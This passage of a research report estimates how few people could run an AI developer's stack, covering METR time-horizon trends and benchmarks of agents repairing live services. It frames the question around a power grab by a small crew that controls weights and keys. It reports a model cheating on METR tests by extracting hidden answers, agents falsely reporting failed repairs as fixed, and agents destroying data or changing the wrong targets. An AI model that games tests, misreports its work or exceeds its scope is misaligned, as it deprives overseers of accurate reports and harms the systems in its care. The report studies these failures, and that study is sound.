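In this example, coverage requires 4.2 people, the volume of escalations requires 0.4, and expertise requires six, so expertise determines the crew size. With two people on call at all times, as at Reflection AI, coverage would require eight or nine people and would determine the crew size instead. Halving the number of escalations would change neither result.

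The volume of escalations would determine how many people are needed only if the assumptions were far too low. One seat provides 168 hours a week, enough for 28 escalations of six hours each. Google's *On-Call* aims for no more than two incidents per shift, which with 12-hour shifts is also 28 a week. On the least favourable reading of the Beam record, in which people had to deal with ten of the 99 failures, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 24 escalations a week and occupy 3.6 people. If each escalation took 24 hours of work instead of six, as some cases of silent corruption might, they would occupy 14 people.

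The expertise figure could also be too low. Lablup and four other organisations shared monitoring data for the Korean cluster. When they ran about 60 machines together, they found a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four machines. *From Detection to Recovery* concludes that no single team could have isolated the cause. A developer's crew may likewise depend on specialists at its suppliers.

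A crew of six or eight is small enough for a leader to choose every member for loyalty. But the formula covers only the work of keeping an existing system running. A group building a new frontier model would also need people to improve it during training. In ByteDance's one-month run, engineers changed the code or data 31 times, about once a day. Even for upkeep, the formula leaves out longer-term engineering projects, on which Google wants its reliability engineers to spend at least half their time.

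### Unattended running time

If escalations take so little time, most of a round-the-clock crew is there to wait for them. The number of people who have to wait depends on how long the stack can run acceptably with no human action (its unattended running time).

| Unattended running time | Hours per week when someone must be available | People working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 168 | 4.2 |
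| 8 hours (a night's sleep) | 112 | 2.8 |
| 16 hours (evening and night) | 56 | 1.4 |
| 64 hours (a weekend) | 40 | 1 |

A crew can also need fewer people if each works longer hours. Three people can staff one position around the clock if each works 56 hours a week. They could probably manage that for two weeks, but a year would be much harder. Being on call is easier than being awake at a desk. Reflection AI's two on-call engineers worked 24-hour shifts, which is possible only because software handles most faults and an alarm sounds when it doesn't.

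At the scaled Llama 3 rate, an escalation occurs about every three days. If the timing is random, the chance of no escalation is 89% over an eight-hour night, 41% over a 64-hour weekend and about 1% over two weeks. To have a 95% chance of no escalation over a weekend, the crew would need agents that resolved 94% of the faults that now reach people. The same chance over two weeks would require agents that resolved about 99%.

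Those percentages are calculated as if every escalation were urgent, but a training run that stops on Saturday can usually restart from its last checkpoint on Monday. The developer loses two days of expensive computing but hardly any progress. On the Korean cluster, some failures came at night or on a weekend, so training stayed down for as long as 53 hours when people had to restart it. The median downtime was 3.3 hours for manual recoveries, compared with 1.9 hours for the four episodes in which automatic retries worked.

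Conspirators might accept an idle cluster more readily than a company would. But if they wanted operations to appear normal, they would need either serving systems that can run unattended for longer than training systems, or more people to watch the serving systems.

Some interruptions happen on a schedule, even when the average failure rate is low. During the Beam run, the credentials that identified the job to other systems expired and the job crashed. On the Korean cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, so the machines couldn't rejoin. The run needed 60 machines to start, and automatic retries failed for hours. Lablup later switched to licences that can move between machines. A small crew could avoid many such failures by listing every expiry date in advance, but missing one could end the unattended period.

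### The last function that needs people

Automating most of the stack may leave the crew almost as large as before. Suppose the same five people share one round-the-clock seat for training, serving, weight storage and security administration. If agents take over everything except security, somebody still has to be available at all hours, so coverage still requires 4.2 people. They may have far less work, and the company may need fewer kinds of expertise.

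The crew can shrink below about five people only when the remaining function can also wait, for instance until morning. Crew size is therefore a poor guide to progress in automation. It could stay near five for years while agents took over one job after another, then fall quickly once they could do the last one reliably. It would reach zero only with AI systems that need no human labour.

The last function is likely to be one where mistakes are hard to undo. Training failures are easier to recover from. In the Beam run, software saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a failure in the training machines erased at most two steps of progress. An agent that fixes a fault 90% of the time and can retry after each failure will fix 99.9% of faults within three attempts, if the attempts are independent.

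*From Detection to Recovery* examined 12 series of automatic restarts, of which eight never got training going again. In one, the run had trained for 25 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. Software bugs and network problems caused most of the unsuccessful series, and restarting didn't fix them. An agent that diagnosed the fault and changed its approach should do better than a program that only retries, though copies of one model may all miss the same problems.

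Silent corruption can become harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. Wan and colleagues point out that one machine's bad result can spread to the whole model when the machines combine their work. The crew can return to a good checkpoint if somebody notices soon, but if weeks pass first, the software may have deleted every good checkpoint, or the crew may have to throw away weeks of training.

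Agents need to be much more reliable when their actions can do permanent damage. An agent that takes 1,000 such actions a year and gets 99.9% of them right has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster that year. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to get 99.995% right.

Storing weights and administering security involve many actions of this kind. An agent clearing out old versions could delete the last good copy of a model or the key needed to read it. One that granted the wrong permission could let an outsider copy the weights, and one that withdrew too many permissions could lock out the people who would repair the damage. No public record of such failures is comparable to Meta's 466 stops. If serious failures happen at random, a developer that has had none in two years could still have a true rate as high as 1.5 a year. With so few failures to learn from, a developer would have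 trouble proving that an agent was ready to work alone.

Google makes a similar distinction in its own operations. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent called AI Operator carries out repairs on its own in minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. If the agent can't find the cause, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of its investigation. A separate safety system runs a trial version of each proposed change and sends the change to a person for approval if the risk looks high. The risk can depend on timing, since taking a group of servers out of use may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when traffic in the region peaks. Engineers can also pause all the agents' actions at once with an emergency control.

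A developer that followed this approach would keep people longest in jobs where a mistake could do permanent damage. Those people would control the permissions, the encryption keys and the copies of the weights, which a leader planning a power grab would need most. A crew of five could therefore help that leader more than its size suggests.

### Replacing broken machines

Agents can restart a server or stop using it, but technicians at the cloud and data-centre companies still have to replace burnt-out parts. During the Beam run, power faults caused most sudden machine failures, and the provider repaired them promptly. Several other power failures made the entire cluster unusable. Reflection AI's software tried to reboot faulty machines or switch them off and on again, and referred some to the provider. Each repaired machine had to pass a test of at least two hours before it could rejoin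 the cluster.

There is no well-documented count of technicians at a large AI data centre, but failure rates allow a rough estimate of their repair work. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the supplier. Suppose this rate applies to eight-GPU servers and each failure takes a technician two hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers, so 58 to 144 would fail each week, enough work for three to seven technicians. Covering nights and weekends could require more, and the estimate leaves out everyone who looks after electricity, cooling and the building.

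At the same rates, a cluster would lose between 1% and 2.5% of its machines in the first two weeks without technicians, and a crew could cover that loss with spares. A 5% reserve would last one to two and a half months. After a year, between a fifth and almost half of the original machines would be out of use. These figures assume that every failed machine stays broken, so they are too pessimistic if a reboot fixes many of them.

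Automation can also use up spare machines faster than hardware breaks. To save time, ByteRobust sometimes removes a whole group of machines when it can't identify the faulty one. In a run on 9,600 GPUs, it might remove eight machines, six or seven of them healthy. Unless software tests the removed machines and puts the healthy ones back, a cluster without staff would keep losing working machines.

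Serving can continue on a shrinking cluster, with slower answers or fewer customers. A training run is less flexible because its software divides the model among a set number of machines, so a person or an agent would have to reorganise it as machines failed. Two weeks without technicians would therefore be a minor problem for a small crew, barring a power failure, but over a year without them it would lose much of the cluster.

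## Trends in the length of task that AI agents can complete

An agent can replace the engineer on call only if it can fix nearly all the faults that automation now leaves to people. The most widely used evidence on this is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

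### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

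The model then attempts the same tasks, with software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR now makes six runs per task. In the original study it made about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task for a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

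The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even odds of success apply across tasks of that length, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

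### The series and its doubling time

The figures for the first five models in the table come from a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, so its current values differ somewhat from those in the table.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
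| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of the estimate) | at least 16 hours | |

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 data gave a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but a shorter one for recent models: 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

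Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. The figure of about four months lies between the highest and lowest estimates and is close to the 131-day one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already given that figure as a possible doubling time for 2024.

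Time horizons are hardest to measure for the newest models. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model and had often guessed how long those tasks would take people. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that were eight hours or longer.

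In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's David Rein warned readers that the same result was extremely noisy. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical accident. METR (2026) also described its task set as nearly saturated in its February progress report. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

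METR has since changed what it tests. In September, METR (2026) tried Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. In a larger update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. The updated chart adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

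*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When the reanalysis allowed for errors in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

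Past growth may not continue at the same rate, even if METR has measured it correctly, because agents now speed up the research that produces better agents. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of model ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

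Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting such scores into horizons. On a similar public index, a rise of about five points has gone with one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the same held for Anthropic's index, scores that rose 1.9 times as fast would nearly halve the doubling time for Anthropic's models. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the doubling time could lengthen again, because growth in spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely.

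### Why operations work needs high reliability

The 50% horizon is useful for comparing models, but a developer couldn't leave a night shift to an agent that solves only half of the faults. If the Llama 3 rate is scaled to 100,000 GPUs, about 2.4 escalations a week reach a person. An agent that solved half of them would have a 9% chance of getting through two weeks without needing help. The chance would be 39% for an agent that solved 80% of them and 95% for one that solved 99%.

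Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retries could have raised its success rate on such tasks from about a half to about two thirds at most. A crew also needs a way to tell when an attempt has failed.

METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success rates but not for 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which good human timings are harder to get. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate was at least 99%, an agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure. METR's January set has 228 tasks of all lengths, and a model that solved all 31 of the longest could still have a true success rate as low as 91% on such tasks.

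### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Without a direct measurement, anyone who wants the 99% horizon has to assume how success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can ruin it, and the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its chance of success then falls in the way a radioactive sample decays. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% has a 25% chance on a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance on a three-hour task. In general *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*), so the horizon at success rate *p* is

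*h* × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2.

The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 1.4% of it. METR's estimates at 80% provide a test of the model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the estimates for o3 and GPT-5. The 50% values in the first three rows of the table are lower than those above because they use METR's older set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
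|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours (minimum) | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Ord's model is too optimistic in all four cases, and by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if each task has its own constant failure rate, the average over easy and hard tasks doesn't behave like a single rate. Agents fail at some short tasks because they are hard, which lowers the 80% horizon, and still complete some long tasks because they are easy.

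If failure rates vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution, with higher rates progressively rarer, the average chance of success at length *t* is 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is METR's logistic curve with *b* equal to 1. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam happens to give about four hours as the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, instead of 3 hours 6 minutes.

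Small differences in the 80% horizon become large differences in the 99% horizon. If the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview is 16 hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, a logistic curve gives about 10 minutes if the 80% horizon is four hours, and about 4 minutes if it is 3 hours 6 minutes. The choice of model matters far more for Opus 4.5. Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a logistic curve through the two measured points gives 7 seconds. The 7-second figure is hard to believe, and probably means that two points in the middle of a curve are a poor guide to its far end.

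METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. But the two have diverged over shorter periods. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. The 80% horizon had mostly caught up by Mythos Preview. It had grown about ninefold since o3, compared with about tenfold for the 50% horizon, although the change of task set makes this comparison rough. Growth at 99% could also stall for several months and then jump, without either showing in the 50% figures.

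### A projection to eight hours at 99%

An agent with a 99% horizon of eight hours could deal reliably with faults lasting six hours, the average length of an incident at Google. It might still fail on faults like the silent corruption that took Meta's staff days to trace. The dates below extrapolate past growth, so their accuracy depends on the curve and doubling time used. They start from the May 2026 estimate for Mythos Preview, with 16 hours taken as its exact 50% horizon and the doubling time held constant.

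| Curve | 99% horizon in May 2026 | Doublings needed | 89-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | 14 minutes | 5.1 | August 2027 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| Logistic, 80% horizon of 4 hours | 10 minutes | 5.6 | September 2027 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| Logistic, 80% horizon of 3 h 6 min | 4 minutes | 6.8 | January 2028 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
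| Logistic, as shallow as for Opus 4.5 | 22 seconds | 10.3 | November 2028 | October 2029 | May 2032 |

Ord's model and the logistic curve through both of Mythos Preview's points give a wait of about 20 to 27 months if the doubling time is four months, and 36 to 48 months if it is seven, which puts the date between early 2028 and mid-2030. The later limit is sensitive to success on short tasks. If that success falls off as it seemed to for Opus 4.5 (last row), the seven-month doubling time puts the date in 2032, even with the same 50% horizon.

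Errors in the horizon estimate affect the projected dates less than errors in the curve. If the true 50% horizon of Mythos Preview was 32 hours instead of 16, every date would come forward by one doubling time, which is four to seven months at the two slower rates. An error of ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction would shift the dates by about five to eight months.

The choice of target affects the timing more. A developer that needed agents to complete only one-hour tasks at 99% reliability would get there three doublings sooner, or 12 to 21 months. One that needed eight-hour tasks at 99.9% would wait 13 to 23 months longer on Ord's model, or 16 to 28 months longer on the logistic curve through both points. An agent with authority to delete weights or change permissions might need to be even more reliable.

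### Tasks in the tests and work on the stack

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are more like the work of running a technical stack than like most other jobs. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the result. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

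In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. None requires the agent to coordinate or compete with other agents, few require it to economise on a scarce resource, and very few penalise mistakes. An engineer repairing a live service faces all three conditions. Other software and other people are changing the system at the same time, spare machines are limited, and a wrong command can take down a service that was only slow. A model that can debug unfamiliar software for hours has an ability that operations work requires, so Witkin goes too far in thinking that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But his objection is a serious one for the 99% projection, which depends on rare failures that are least likely to show up in tasks where mistakes carry little penalty.

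Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI has found something similar in its own work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, although Mythos Preview had reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks months earlier.

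METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. A newcomer might need most of a day to diagnose the cache failure that Palcuie already knows, so work that takes an experienced engineer eight hours may count as a much longer task on METR's scale. Naam says estimates of this gap run as high as tenfold, which would add another 13 to 23 months to the projection. An agent with the records of every past outage might close part of the gap, since it would have context that a newcomer lacks.

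Cheating can change a time horizon more than any of this. In June tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model used code hidden in an early submission to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

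The 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 hours if METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The lower figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The gap equals 4.6 doublings, or 18 to 32 months of progress at the two slower rates. Cheating is also a practical concern for anyone who leaves a stack to agents. An agent that games a test might also silence an alarm and report the fault as fixed, and a crew of four would have little time to check.

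How long the stack could run unattended depends on how often faults occur as well as how many the agent can solve, and one night may have no faults while another has twenty. A time horizon measures the length of individual tasks. As METR points out, a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Even a true eight-hour horizon at 99% reliability therefore would not mean that the stack could run for eight hours with nobody watching. An agent that solved 99% of escalations would leave one unsolved about every ten months if there were 2.4 a week, and about every ten days if there were ten a day. The agent would also have to notice that something was wrong before it could begin, whereas METR's tasks come with instructions.

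## Controlled tests of AI agents on operations work

METR measures time horizons on tasks in which only the agent changes the system and mistakes do little harm. Several research groups have built tests that are closer to an on-call shift. They start a working online service, break something in it, give an agent monitoring data and a set of commands, and check whether the service recovers. Most of these tests run on Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and restarts other programs across a group of machines.

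### Repairing a live service

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 repair tasks in three applications: a workplace chat service modelled on Slack, a business-management program and an online shop. In a typical task, the database has too few connections available or a queue runs out of memory, and simulated users keep sending requests while the agent works. Twelve of the tasks combine two or more faults.

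The agent has an hour, can read logs and measurements, and may change only certain settings. After it declares the repair finished, a program measures errors and speed for three minutes under fresh traffic. The program also restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and damaged no protected data. The agent passes only if every check succeeds. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials, testing each model three times on every task at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before acting.

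GPT-6 Astra had the best result, at its second-highest setting. Its pass rate there is 64.3% in the abstract but 60.0% (36 of 60 trials) in a breakdown by task. The abstract may leave out four trials, since 36 of 56 is 64.3%. Across all settings, Astra passed an average of 59% of its trials, Opus 5.5 54%, and the weakest model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 26%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Astra is 43% to 74%.

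Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. Of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, 1,638 (55%) included every change in the reference solution. Only 966 of these runs (59%) passed; the other 672 still failed.

About half of those 672 runs failed only because the service was still unhealthy. Sometimes a queue was still draining when the agent declared success. More often the agent hadn't cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. In another 329 runs the agent failed a safety check, most often by undoing its own repair. In 145 of them it moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it raised the number of database connections past the limit after first setting it correctly.

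Agents that made no further changes after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Within the same task, runs that finished within two minutes of their last correct change also did better than those that took five minutes or more, on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data to compare. An experienced engineer would leave the settings alone while the service settled, and a developer could build that rule into the software around the agent. The rule could have raised the pass rate across all ten models from 35% to at most 58%, assuming every run with the full fix had passed.

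More reasoning appeared to help much less. Among the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of a run more than doubled. The confidence interval for that 4.6-point gain runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, so there may be no real improvement.

Repeated attempts would also leave some faults unrepaired. Astra failed all 15 trials on each of four of the 20 tasks. On one of those four, Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15. (The paper's two breakdowns by task disagree about some other tasks, but both show Astra failing these four.) A developer might therefore repair more faults by using several different models than by running many copies of the best one, if it could tell which model's repair had worked.

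That is difficult because the agents often reported success when they had failed. The agent declared the repair finished in 84% of the 1,948 failures and hit a limit before doing so in the other 317. Astra ran out of time more often than most models, but it declared success in about 68% of its failures.

Fu and colleagues also built a version of one task that no agent could solve, because an outside process broke the database again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had stopped checking after a test write happened to succeed just before the fault returned.

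### Many faults at once

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep a service running when faults overlap. A program injects about 60 faults in an hour into one of three demonstration applications, quadrupling the rate over the hour, and removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. About six are active at any time. Some are wrong settings or machines that have run out of resources, and others are plausible software changes that have passed the service's own tests. Nobody tells the agent that anything is wrong, so it has to find faults from the alerts. It starts every two minutes, reads them, and has 110 seconds to act.

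For each fault, an agent earns a third of the credit for linking the fault's alerts to an incident, another third for then naming the right service and component, and the last third for also repairing the fault in time. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100. It combined Keep, an open-source program that groups alerts by fixed rules, with one call to the model Kimi K2.5 per turn. A script without any AI model, which restarted programs, undid changes or added copies according to a table, came second with 33.5.

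Almost none of this credit came from repairs. The script repaired the largest share of faults before the program removed them, at just 2.4%. In the main runs, only three faults went through all three stages. In 7 of the 19 configurations, users had worse service than if nobody had acted.

More than half of the agents' actions reached a service with an active fault, but the agents usually applied the wrong remedy. In one run, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code identified a service that had supposedly been updated to a nonexistent version. Undoing the update would have fixed the service, but the agent first tried two settings changes and another edit that the system rejected. It undid the update only two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, too late to get any credit.

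These results probably make current agents look much worse than they are. Tian and colleagues used only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for their low cost, and kept spending below $8 a run. The agents had only 110 seconds at a time, so they couldn't work on a difficult fault without interruption. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that the fault rate is artificial. At the Llama 3 rate, scaled to 100,000 GPUs, a cluster would stop only about twice an hour.

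Tian and colleagues also ran one agent under lighter conditions, leaving each fault in place until the end of the run. It repaired half the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the main test. Those runs differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop. But a single power failure can set off dozens of alerts at once, so a small crew would need agents that can handle overlapping faults.

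### Unfamiliar faults and wrong diagnoses

Agents do far better when they get one problem at a time. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave them 90 problems, with up to 30 minutes for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all older than the best ones in Incident-Arena. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, with a specialised agent program called Stratus. Kimi K2.5 repaired about 40% of the problems with the same program, but no system using Kimi K2.5 in SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.3%. The two tests used different agent programs and faults, but such a large gap suggests that test conditions can matter more than the model.

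Clark and colleagues also asked each agent to explain the cause of the failure. Claude Code had the highest rate of getting both the explanation and the repair right, at 60.7%. Depending on the agent, between 22% and 62% of runs with a wrong explanation still ended in a working repair. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, and others tried one change after another until the service recovered. Such repairs may be enough to keep a service running overnight, but the cause can remain and bring the fault back.

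All the agents were worse at diagnosis when Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances, which are common in real systems. They tended to blame the first unusual thing they found. Fu and colleagues report a related problem from ORCA-bench, a test by Gong and colleagues that uses recorded data instead of a running service. Nothing is wrong in 195 of its 1,079 tasks, and the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An agent that could also change the system might then try to repair something that had been working.

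Most of the SREGym problems came from earlier tests or closely resembled them. Thirteen were of new types, such as disk errors and failures with more than one cause. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right 61% of the time on the older problems and 28% of the time on the new ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fell from 58% to 15% with GPT-5.4. In one problem, a disk occasionally returned errors, but the agents blamed the way the application handled them and none suggested checking the disk.

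This weakness matters for training. Software already replaces most dead machines, so the hardware faults that reach people tend to be similarly subtle, such as silent data corruption.

Another group of new problems involved overloads that keep themselves going. A brief shortage of computing power makes requests fail, the application sends them all again, and the repeated requests keep the system overloaded after the shortage has passed. To fix this properly, an agent has to find both the shortage and the setting that causes so many repeats, and none did. Anthropic's recurring cache failure is a similar problem.

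A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe repair either. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Qi and colleagues in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

### Damage that outlasts the repair

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the state in which agents leave a system. It tested 18 combinations of model and agent program on 12 tasks, with full administrator access and usually half an hour for each task. The tasks include restoring power to a machine, rebuilding damaged storage and correcting the settings of Slurm, a program that many research centres use to share out a cluster's computing time. Claude Code with the model Claude Fable 5 did best, completing 28 of 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). Two of the 12 tasks had no perfect result, even counting the best of three attempts.

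Across all combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last (for example, through a restart), and only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from two tasks, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. But a developer that monitored only whether its service was responding would overestimate how well its agents had done the work.

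An agent can destroy data it needs while investigating a problem. In one task, the agent must use a separate log of recent changes to recover data missing from a damaged database. If it opens the database in the ordinary way before copying the log, the database software may discard the log. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made a mistake of this kind at least once. A crew would need to be very sure that an agent wouldn't make a similar mistake with the last good copy of a model's weights.

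The widest reported gap between agents and people also comes from databases. Fu and colleagues report that in DBA-Bench, a test by Chen and colleagues on live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. These figures may come from an early version of the test, because Fu and colleagues describe it as having 106 cases on one kind of database, whereas *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 241 cases on two kinds.

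Zhao and colleagues ran their own test of newer models on 454 database problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 56.24 and most agents scored below 45. The score combines the database's performance after the repair with another model's marks for the agent's written report, so it isn't the share of problems solved. They also picked problems that had been difficult for an earlier agent. Current models may therefore have closed part of the gap in DBA-Bench, but the two tests are too different to show how much.

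An agent can also do damage while carrying out an ordinary request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old files, undoing a release or archiving a failed model checkpoint. Each job had 32 versions of its instructions. Some versions left the intended action unclear, some referred to the target only as "the old one" when several things fit, and some placed the job on a shared live system where nobody could undo a mistake. The five combinations of agent program and model could act without asking permission.

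The agents acted on the wrong thing, or did more than the job required, in 55.8% to 67.8% of all runs according to the abstract, but the findings give this as a share of only the runs in which the agent acted. When an agent changed the wrong thing, it was usually because the target was unclear. The agents were hardly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious.

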